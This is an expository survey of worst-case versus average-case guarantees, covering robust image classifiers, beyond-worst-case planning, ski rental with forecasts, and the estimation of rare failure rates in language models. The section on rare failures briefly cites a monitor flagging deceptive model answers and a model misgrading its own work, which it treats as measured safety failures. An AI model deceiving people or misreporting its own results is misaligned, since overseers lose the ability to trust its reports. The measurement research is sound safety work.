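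### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

Adversarial training treats an image as unsafe if even one permitted change causes a mistake. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) point out in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* that this puts an image for which 1% of permitted changes cause mistakes in the same category as one for which 99% do.

In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed counting an image as a failure only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of random changes to it cause a mistake. For a general loss, this replaces the maximum over changes with a quantile. Quantiles are hard to minimise directly, so they minimised the tail average, the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of changes, which is never lower than the quantile. For each image, their program draws random changes, adjusts the threshold $t$ in the CVaR formula, and updates the classifier using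 only the losses above $t$.

They also showed why tolerating a few failures can add much less error than tolerating none. In a simplified problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any fixed $\rho$ above 0 and up to one half, but need not shrink at all for $\rho = 0$. This is because a random change in many dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction that leads to a mistake. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, a typical random change moves a point in that direction by only about 1/55 of the permitted distance, while an attacker can move it the full distance.

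Their CIFAR-10 results, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, were as follows.

| Training method | Ordinary images correct | Correct under attack | Correct for at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Tail average | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method kept nearly all of the ordinary accuracy and did best against random changes, but it gave no useful protection against an attacker. The second formula for CVaR explains why. A tail average over the worst 1% prepares the classifier for a distribution that makes no change more than 100 times as likely. An attacker who always picks one exact change out of a continuous range isn't bound by that limit. Lowering $\rho$ made the classifiers more resistant to attack but reduced their ordinary accuracy.

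### Later comparisons

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 classifiers and seven sets of images. They concluded that adversarial training usually protects against random changes better than methods designed for that purpose. They suggested that separate methods for random changes might have little practical use.

That ranking depends on which images are scored. Zhang and colleagues scored only images that the classifier gets right before any change, arguing that a stable wrong answer isn't robustness. They reported that the 2022 code had included the other images, and treated this as an error. But under Robey and colleagues' published formula, a stable wrong answer already counts as a failure. Leaving out the misclassified images favours classifiers that make more mistakes on unchanged images.

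Multiplying the new scores by ordinary accuracy gives the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both before any change and after at least 99% of random changes. These results are for one standard design on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Ordinary images correct | Of those, correct for at least 99% of random changes | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
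| One random change per image | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Tail average | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

By this measure, the simplest method, which adds one random change to each training image, does best, and adversarial training does worst. But when the random changes are almost four times as large as those in training, adversarial training gives the right answer for about 80% of altered images, compared with 66% for training on random changes and 61% for the tail average.

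The tail-average method's ordinary accuracy was also lower in the rerun, at 89.9% instead of the 93.8% originally reported. The classifier got 33% of images right under one attack but none under two stronger ones.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, ranked classifiers differently from PRBench. They calculated a lower bound on the probability that a classifier is right about a random image after a random change, without leaving out any images. On CIFAR-10, the tail-average classifier had the highest bound of the six they tested, at over 90.6%, and an adversarially trained one came second at just above 80%. They also criticised the tolerance level $\rho$ because evaluators must justify this extra number, and because scores are hard to compare when evaluators choose different values.

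*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) makes adversarial training less extreme by drawing damaging changes at random instead of searching for the worst one, and by giving less weight to those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, with one standard design, this barely changed ordinary accuracy. It raised the score against the largest random changes from 77.0% to 80.6%, but lowered accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 32.5%.

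The paper attributes the lower accuracy under attack to the reduced weight on extreme cases, but its own comparisons suggest that the random draws caused it. Accuracy under attack was still only 32.2% without the weights, and it stayed at 45.8% when the researchers added the weights to standard adversarial training.

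## Guaranteeing a floor while raising the average

The measures in the previous section combine worst-case and average performance into one number. A designer can instead keep the two scores separate, by requiring every run to reach a minimum value, or floor, and then choosing the system with the best average among those that do. If the floor is $c$, the problem is

$$\max_S\ V_{\text{avg}}(S) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{worst}}(S) \ge c$$

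When the measure is a cost, the floor becomes an upper limit and the designer minimises the average. Bruyère and colleagues named this approach *beyond worst-case synthesis*. If the probability model behind the average is wrong, the average may be worse than expected, but the floor still holds.

### Getting to work within an hour

In their main example, someone has to get to work within 60 minutes and wants the shortest average journey. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 21 minutes in light traffic (probability 0.2), 31 in medium traffic (0.7) and 71 in heavy traffic (0.1).

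The trip by train takes 37 minutes, including 2 minutes to reach the station, if the train leaves on time, but the train is late with probability 0.1. Each time it is late, the traveller can wait and try again, which adds 4 minutes, or return home, which adds 3 minutes, and then cycle for 45 minutes.

| Plan | Average (minutes) | Longest (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | 71 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 |
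| Train, however many delays | 37.44 | No limit |
| Train, but bicycle after three delays | 37.45 | 58 |

The car has the best average but can break the limit. The last plan takes 37, 41 or 45 minutes if the train leaves after zero, one or two delays. After three delays, the journey takes 2 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 45 = 58 minutes. The average is

$$0.9 \times 37 + 0.09 \times 41 + 0.009 \times 45 + 0.001 \times 58 \approx 37.45$$

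This plan needs memory because the right choice in the waiting room depends on how many delays there have been. If a traveller following a memoryless plan always waits, a long enough series of delays breaks the limit. If the traveller always returns home, the plan requires taking the train again, since it prescribes the same choice at home every time, and this loop can repeat forever. The only memoryless plan that meets the limit is to cycle from the start, which is 7.5 minutes slower on average. When only the worst case or only the average matters, some memoryless plan is always optimal for this kind of problem.

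### Finding the best plan within a cost limit

The algorithm for problems like this one, where the system must reach a target and every step has a positive cost, deals with the limit first:

1. Make a copy of each place for every number of minutes that may have passed, up to the limit.
2. Delete every copy from which the environment could push the total over the limit.
3. Find the plan with the lowest expected cost in the graph that remains.

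Every path left after the second step meets the limit, so the third step is an ordinary average-case problem. In the example, the second step rules out the car because the journey could take 71 minutes. It also rules out waiting after a third delay, because a fourth would bring the journey to 62 minutes. After one or two delays, waiting and going home are both still possible, and waiting has the lower average.

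The copies also supply the memory, since each records the time already spent. Their number grows with the value of the limit, not with the number of digits needed to write it. A 60-minute limit needs about 60 copies of each place if time is counted in minutes, but 3.6 million if it is counted in milliseconds. A running time that grows this way is called *pseudo-polynomial*.

A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely, because Bruyère and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. They started from the problem of deciding whether at least $K$ subsets of a given list of numbers each have a total of at most $L$. In their game, coin tosses select a random subset, and its total determines how much time has passed. The system then chooses between a route that is faster on average but sometimes very slow and a route that is slower on average but safe. It can risk the first route only if the subset's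 total is at most $L$, so the best achievable average determines how many subsets are that small.

### Keeping a long-run average above a floor

A long-run average requires a different method, because a system can fall below the floor and recover later. Slides by Bruyère and colleagues give an example in which a system repeatedly chooses between two two-step loops. The safe loop gives a reward of 1 at each step. The risky loop gives 0 and then either −1 or 9, with equal probability. It averages 2 per step, but would average −0.5 if the second step always gave −1. The floor requires the long-run average to be above 0.

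The system can meet the floor by taking the risky loop ten times and adding up the payments. If the total is above 0, it starts another ten risky loops. If not, it takes the safe loop six times before starting another ten risky loops. Ten risky loops lose at most 10 and six safe ones gain 12, so the long-run average is above 0 whatever the environment does.

With random payments, the total is 0 or less only if at most one of the ten risky loops pays 9, which has probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. The system therefore rarely needs the safe loop, and its average is about 1.994. With 20 risky loops and 11 safe ones, the average rises to about 1.9999. As the risky stretches get longer, the probability of needing to recover falls exponentially, while the recovery time grows only polynomially.

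As with some liveness requirements, only a strategy with unlimited memory can reach the best possible average, here exactly 2, and still meet the floor. The floor costs almost nothing because the system can always make up its losses. Where it can't, the floor may rule out the most rewarding parts of the graph. The full algorithm for long-run averages therefore has four main steps:

1. Delete every state from which the environment could hold the long-run average at or below the floor.
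2. Find the regions where the system can stay for ever under the probability model and still meet the floor.
3. Find the strategy that leads to the regions with the best averages.
4. Inside a region, alternate between the strategy with the best average and the one with the best worst case.

If the environment ever makes a move that the model gave probability zero, the system switches permanently to the strategy with the best worst case. This protects the floor without affecting the average.

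### What the combination costs to compute

*Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) compares the difficulty of the combined problems with that of the separate ones. The table also reflects a later advance on long-run averages.

| Problem | Worst case only | Average only | Average with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of reaching a target | Polynomial | Polynomial | Pseudo-polynomial, NP-hard |
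| Long-run average, as known in 2014 | In NP and coNP | Polynomial | In NP and coNP |
| Long-run average, since November 2026 | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Memory needed, for both kinds of score | None | None | Up to pseudo-polynomial |

The last column of the third row follows from the second. Bruyère and colleagues showed that the combined problem for long-run averages can be solved in polynomial time if mean-payoff games can, and the algorithm that Kalai listed in November 2026 solves those games in polynomial time. Adding a floor therefore makes the problem harder for total costs but leaves it polynomial for long-run averages, although the strategy may need a lot of memory.

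The best average that respects a requirement may also be unattainable. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) gives the example of a program that may retry a step that succeeds half the time, but must not retry for ever. If the program stops after at most $N$ attempts, it succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$, which is about 99.9% for ten attempts. The designer can bring this probability as close to 100% as they like by allowing more attempts, but it never reaches 100% because the program must eventually stop even if every attempt fails.

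Yamauchi and Tei show that, for a broad class of such requirements, deciding whether a program with finite memory can reach a given target is coNP-complete. Deciding whether any such program achieves the best possible value is harder, unless NP equals coNP. It may therefore be better for a designer to set a target than to ask for the optimum.

### Ski rental and the competitive ratio

*Algorithms with predictions* also pair a guarantee that always holds with better performance under expected conditions. The standard example is *ski rental*. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for $b$ units, without knowing how many days the season will last. With hindsight, the best cost of a season of $x$ days is the smaller of $x$ and $b$. The *competitive ratio* of a plan is the largest factor by which it can exceed that cost:

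$$\max_x\ \frac{\text{cost}(x)}{\min(x, b)}$$

Suppose skis cost 10 units to buy and 1 unit a day to rent. A skier who rents for nine days and buys on the tenth pays at most 19, when 10 would have been enough, so the worst-case ratio is 1.9. No other fixed buying day has a lower worst-case ratio. If the season ends on the day of purchase, a skier who buys on day 9 pays 18 instead of 9, and one who buys on day 11 pays 20 instead of 10.

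Suppose the skier also has a forecast of the season's length, which may be wrong. In 2018, Purohit and colleagues proposed a rule with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least $b$ days, the skier buys on day $\lambda b$, and otherwise on day $b/\lambda$, with both numbers rounded up. The cost is at most $1 + \lambda$ times the best possible if the forecast is right, and $1 + 1/\lambda$ times if it is wrong. Researchers call these two ratios *consistency* and *robustness*.

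With $\lambda = 0.5$, the limits are 1.5 and 3. If skis cost 10 and the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys on day 5 and pays 4 + 10 = 14. This is 1.4 times the lowest possible cost if the season is long, but 2.8 times if it ends on day 5. If the forecast is for a short season, the skier buys on day 20. The skier then pays the lowest possible cost if the forecast is correct, but pays 29 instead of 10 if the season lasts 20 days or more.

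A smaller $\lambda$ means more trust in the forecast. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the limits are 1.2 and 6. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the skier does what the forecast recommends, and a wrong forecast can be arbitrarily costly. With $\lambda = 1$, the skier buys on day $b$ regardless of the forecast, and both limits are 2.

Trust can also be a probability. Suppose the skier thinks the forecast is right with probability $p$ and assumes the highest ratio whenever it is wrong. The expected ratio is then at most

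$$p(1+\lambda) + (1-p)\Big(1 + \frac1\lambda\Big)$$

This is lowest when $\lambda = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ suits a skier who expects the forecast to be right 80% of the time. If it is right only half the time, $\lambda = 1$ is best and the skier should ignore the forecast.

### Which trade-offs are possible

If the forecast is for a very long season, no fixed buying day gives a better trade-off. To keep the ratio within $1 + \lambda$ when the forecast is right, the skier can spend at most $\lambda b$ on rent before buying. If the season then ends on the day of the purchase, the skier has paid about $\lambda b + b$, which is $1 + 1/\lambda$ times the $\lambda b$ that renting throughout would have cost.

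*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows that other forecasts allow better results. The table gives examples for skis that cost 10 and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Forecast | Original rule | Ratio if right | Ratio if wrong, at most | Better rule | Ratio if right | Ratio if wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | Buy on day 20 | 1 | 2.9 | Buy on day 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
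| 12 days | Buy on day 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | Buy on day 13 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 days | Buy on day 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | Buy on day 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

If the forecast is 12 days, renting the whole time costs only 2 more than buying at once, so it is better to wait to buy until the forecast has proved wrong.

A forecast can also be a probability distribution over the length of the season. As in the commuting problem, *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) first fixes an upper limit on the competitive ratio. It then chooses, from the randomised buying plans that meet this limit, the one that does best under the forecast distribution. When skis cost 50 and the limit is 1.7, this method did better under the forecast distribution than versions of the 2018 rule with the same limit. Only a randomised plan can meet that limit, because the best fixed buying day has a ratio of 1.98.

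A skier who does not know how accurate the distribution is faces a steeper trade-off. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures the extra cost as an amount of money instead of a ratio. Its algorithm has an extra cost of order $\sqrt{b}$ if the distribution is exactly right and $b \log b$ if it is badly wrong. The paper proves that any algorithm with the first guarantee can have an extra cost of order $b \log b$ in the second case, so the trade-off is the best possible up to constant factors.

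### Who sets the floor

None of these methods determines how strict the guarantee should be. In the commuting example, the 60-minute limit comes from the time of a meeting, and other limits lead to different plans.

| Limit (minutes) | Best plan | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | None | – |
| 45 to 49 | Bicycle | 45 |
| 50 to 53 | Train, but bicycle after one delay | 38.3 |
| 54 to 57 | Train, but bicycle after two delays | 37.53 |
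| 58 to 70 | Train, but bicycle after three or more delays | About 37.45 |
| 71 or more | Car | 33 |

Relaxing the limit from 45 to 50 minutes saves 6.7 minutes on average, while relaxing it from 50 to 70 saves less than one. A designer who calculates such a table can see how much time each limit adds on average, but still has to decide how bad it would be to arrive late.

The designer also has to decide what the floor applies to. Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, give the example of a power plant that must supply 10 megawatts on average. The plant could meet this requirement by supplying 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23. They therefore study floors on the average over short windows of time. If the maximum window length is fixed, the best average subject to such a floor can be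 computed in polynomial time. A system may also need several floors at once, such as one on speed and one on energy use. *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives* (2015) studies this problem for long-run averages.

If no system meets the floor, the algorithm of Bruyère and colleagues returns only "no". One response is to relax the floor to the best worst case that any system can guarantee, which is 45 minutes in the commuting example. Few systems may meet the new floor, or so many that it is useless, as in Harsanyi's example, where both jobs carry a risk of death.

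Another response is to let some runs miss the floor. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, consider a commuter who wants to arrive within 40 minutes at least 95% of the time. No plan can guarantee 40 minutes. Their version of the example has a slightly shorter wait for a late train, and the commuter arrives within 40 minutes 90% of the time by car and 99% of the time by train. Like any quantile, this requirement does not limit how late the commuter is on the remaining days.

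When the floor consists of several goals, a designer can give up some of them. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives each goal a value and looks for the most valuable set that a system can guarantee together. Suppose a robot should deliver a parcel (worth 5), return to its charger (3) and stay out of a corridor (1). The algorithm first checks whether any strategy guarantees all three. If none does, it tries the first two, which are worth 8, and continues in descending order of total value until it finds a set that some strategy can guarantee. If the designer valued avoiding the corridor at 4 instead of 1, the algorithm would try the parcel and the corridor second, and the robot might not be guaranteed to return to its charger.

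## Estimating each value from a limited number of test runs

The guarantees described so far come from a model of the system. Many systems are too complicated to model in full, so testers run them and record what happens. A sample of runs is usually good evidence about the average but poor evidence about the worst case.

If the values of runs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, however many different runs are possible. For example, the earlier system with 100 equally likely runs had a mean cost of 2.35 and a standard deviation of 9.97, so the standard error after 10,000 test runs is about 0.1.

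Now suppose the system also has a one-in-a-million chance of a run that costs 10,000. This raises the true mean by only 0.01 but the highest cost from 100 to 10,000. A sample of 10,000 test runs has a 99% chance of including no such run. If it includes none, the sample mean is still about right, but the highest cost in the sample is 100 times too low.

Averages are also hard to estimate if the measured values have no known limit. If the rare run had a value of a billion, it would add 1,000 to the mean, and the sample would probably miss that too. But if every value lies between 0 and 1, the mean of 10,000 random runs has a probability of over 99.9% of being within 0.02 of the true mean, whatever the distribution. No number of random runs gives a similar limit on the worst case, because an untested run could always be worse.

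### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the others. It gets through $n$ runs without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if $n$ independent runs produce no failures, $3/n$ is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in $n$ runs. The true rate could be just below the bound or many orders of magnitude lower.

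*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares a code-writing language model before and after training meant to prevent a particular security mistake. Typically, neither version made the mistake in 2,000 runs. That puts both rates below about 0.15%, but it doesn't show whether the training helped. It took about 350,000 runs to show that it did.

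Developers usually measure rare failures by counting them over a set of test runs. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.17% of answers to 100,000 prompts as deceptive, and another in which a model never misgraded its work in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the second result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.11%, or one in 930.

Confirming a very low error rate requires a very long test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying non-stop. If one such error occurred during the test, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

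Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. If a system fails with probability $p$ and is run $n$ times, the relative standard error of the counted failure rate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so getting it down to 10% takes about $100/p$ runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is $10^{11}$ runs for a one-in-a-billion failure.

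The rule of three also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If no input is more than $K$ times as likely in use as in the tests, the earlier ratio bound raises the limit to $3K/n$.

### How likely the next run is to be the worst

A tester who has seen $n$ runs can also calculate the chance that the next one will be worse than all of them. Suppose the runs are independent, come from the same distribution and never tie. Each of the $n+1$ runs is then equally likely to be the worst, so the next run sets a new record with probability

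$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This holds for every distribution. By the same argument, at least one of the next $m$ runs is worse than all of the first $n$ with probability $m/(n+m)$. If developers test a system 1,000 times and people then use it a million times, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one run in use is worse than every test run.

The formula gives no information about how much worse it will be. Suppose one server's delays are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, while another's exceed $x$ seconds with probability $1/x$, for every $x$ above 1. After 999 runs, each server has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting a new record on the next run. The first server's new record can't exceed 10 seconds. The second's has a one-in-ten chance of being more than ten times the old one. (The second server's average delay is infinite, so sampling can't estimate that either.)

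### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this with 313 harmful requests and five models that their developers had trained to be safe. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always picking the most likely next word. They then sampled 10,000 random answers to each request and used an automatic judge to decide which were harmful.

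| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected the ranking. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples each, it gave harmful answers to more.

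Such reversals can happen because the first column is closer to an average and the second is closer to a worst case. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering harmfully on 2% of requests and is always safe on the rest, while another has a 0.1% chance of answering harmfully on every request. With one answer per request, the first model looks worse, with an expected 1% of answers harmful against 0.1% for the second. With 1,000 answers per request, the first model gives at least one harmful answer to 2% of requests, and the second does so for about 63%.

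Repeated sampling also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If each request is sampled 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The percentages in the last column are therefore only as reliable as the judge is on very rare cases.

### Searching for bad inputs

Testers can search for a bad run instead of waiting for one. They might start with an input that gives a slightly bad result, try small changes to it, keep whichever change makes the result worst, and repeat. Any bad run they find proves that the worst case is at least that bad.

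Searching for the worst case by small improvements works if those improvements lead towards the bad inputs, and it can fail if they don't. Suppose a program crashes only when a user enters one particular 20-digit number. Numbers close to it give normal results, as all the others do, so the search can't tell whether it is getting closer. Trying every 20-digit number at a million a second would take about three million years.

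A search that finds no worse input therefore proves nothing about the inputs it did not try. For example, the image classifier trained on the tail average looked partly resistant to one attack, but stronger attacks defeated it completely. Only a method that covers every run, such as exhaustive verification, can rule out a worse input.

Yang and colleagues note that finding an input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure occurs. An opponent who can choose the input needs to find it only once, but estimating the average case requires knowing the failure's probability.

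### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare failure by making it common and then correcting for the change. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of run $x$, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The tester draws runs from another distribution $q$, under which failures are more frequent, and gives each run the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. This leaves the expected value unchanged:

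$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[h(x)] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

The estimate is the average of $h(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$ over the sampled runs.

For example, suppose a company keeps copies of a file on ten drives, each of which fails in a given year with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The company loses the file if all ten fail, which happens with probability $10^{-10}$. In a simulation where each drive fails with probability 0.5, all ten fail about once in 1,024 runs. Each of these runs has a weight of $(0.1/0.5)^{10}$, or about $10^{-7}$. About 98 of 100,000 simulated runs end in a loss, which is enough to estimate the probability with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need $10^{12}$ runs for the same precision.

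The method requires $q$ to give a positive probability to every failure that can happen. In practice, $q$ must also make every important kind of failure common enough to appear in the sample. Suppose a fire can destroy all ten drives at once, with a probability of one in a million, and the simulation leaves that probability unchanged. The true probability of losing the file is then about one in a million. But about nine times out of ten, 100,000 runs include no fire, and the estimate is still about $10^{-10}$, which is 10,000 times too low.

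The estimate is still correct on average, because the occasional sample that includes a fire gives a result of about $10^{-5}$, but that is little help to a tester with only one sample. Testers often check an estimate by looking at how evenly the weights are spread. In a sample without fires, every loss has the same weight, so this check does not reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues warn of this problem in language models, where a failure can occur through a vast number of different sentences. If the simulation left out fires, more runs would never correct the estimate.

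Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked the results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm estimates for much rarer answers.

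### Tests on events with known probabilities

To test an estimator on very rare events, researchers need events whose true probabilities they know. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of English words or pieces of code, and asked how often a given word or word fragment would be the model's top prediction for what comes next.

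For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs ($2^{32}$) and chose 256 outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times ($2^{16}$). With so few runs, ordinary sampling almost always returns 0, so it can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method for estimating how often a model produces a chosen output. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the output more likely. The other kind records numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the output. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. They stress that importance sampling is at least as hard as searching for bad inputs, because if it finds none, its estimate is usually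 0.

The estimates were adjusted with a curve fitted to known probabilities before the methods were scored. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a tester would not have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to 0 for the rarest outputs.

Parulekar and Liu instead used *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps. If $s$ measures how close a run is to failure and the levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_m$ end at failure itself, then

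$$P(s \ge L_m) = P(s \ge L_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{m} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine levels, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. At each level, the method keeps the samples that reached it, copies them, and varies the copies to see how many reach the next level. It needs a measure that rises as a sample gets closer to failure, so it also wouldn't work on the program that crashes on one 20-digit number.

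Their method applies splitting to the numbers inside the model and assumes a particular distribution for them. It was less biased than the older methods, but its ranking depended on the scoring rule. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. The smallest true probabilities are also uncertain, because an output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

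*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to prompts and responses, using steps of increasing severity. The method does not require access to the model's internal numbers.

Yang and colleagues improved importance sampling for answers that a model generates at random. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were simple, such as whether a chosen word appears in the answer, because researchers can calculate their probabilities accurately. At each step of an ordinary run, the model computes the probability that the chosen word comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears helps researchers estimate how likely the word is to appear, even from runs where it never does.

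For single-word events rarer than $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including setup. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of $10^{-7}$ from one of $10^{-9}$, but not to detect that a failure has become twice as common. Harmful behaviour is harder to define than the appearance of a word, so the method may work less well on it.

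Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, kept the original model and changed how they allocated their samples. As the model writes, their method copies partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and a toxic ending counted as a failure.

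Over 40 repetitions, the average estimates from the best versions of this method came within about 5% of the reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, while the average from Angell and colleagues' estimator was 35% above it. This comparison is uncertain because the reference comes from only 13 toxic endings in 1,048,576 samples, which gives it a standard error of about 28%. Individual estimates also varied by more than the probability itself. The most efficient version needed a little under half as many samples as ordinary sampling, a far smaller gain than Yang and colleagues reported for their much rarer events.

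Liu and colleagues' method showed a clearer advantage in a second test, in which they widened the definition of a toxic story after collecting their samples. This raised the true probability from about $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. When they reused the old samples, most versions of their method gave estimates within 2% of the new value, while Angell and colleagues' estimator was 58% too low because its samples concentrated on stories that met the old definition and included too few that met only the new one.

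Reichherzer and colleagues combined importance sampling with extrapolation. They measured the failure rate where failures were common and used the trend to estimate it where they were rare. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method could estimate rates down to about $10^{-5}$ from around 1,000 checked runs, but it requires access to the model from both before and after its safety training.

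Some researchers hope to avoid sampling altogether. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of a simple kind of neural network directly from its structure. So far the method works for wide networks with random starting values, but not for trained ones.

### Extrapolating from the worst runs so far

*Extreme value extrapolation* uses the worst runs in a test to predict how bad the worst run would be in a much larger set of runs. It relies on a mathematical result that, for a wide range of distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns.

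Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to language models. They first measured the probability $p$ that each test question leads to a bad answer, which can be positive even if no bad answer has appeared. They converted it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assumed that the share of questions with a score above $\tau$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

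$$\log P(\psi > \tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extended the line. Suppose one question in 100 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance of a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-3}$ chance. This tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by 3/4. If the line continues, one question in 10,000 has at least a $10^{-2.25}$ chance, or about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 has at least a 2% chance.

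Jones and colleagues tested this with computer-generated requests for dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

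*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind such forecasts. The first is that the straight line continues well beyond the data, which is false for many common distributions, including the bell curve. The second is that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst runs. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, while ten billion prompts in use would produce about a hundred failures. If the failure has nothing in common with the behaviour on ordinary prompts, the scores on those prompts cannot be used to predict it.

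They tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would start with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had drawn both their test and forecast questions from the same computer-generated set, and real prompts may be more varied.

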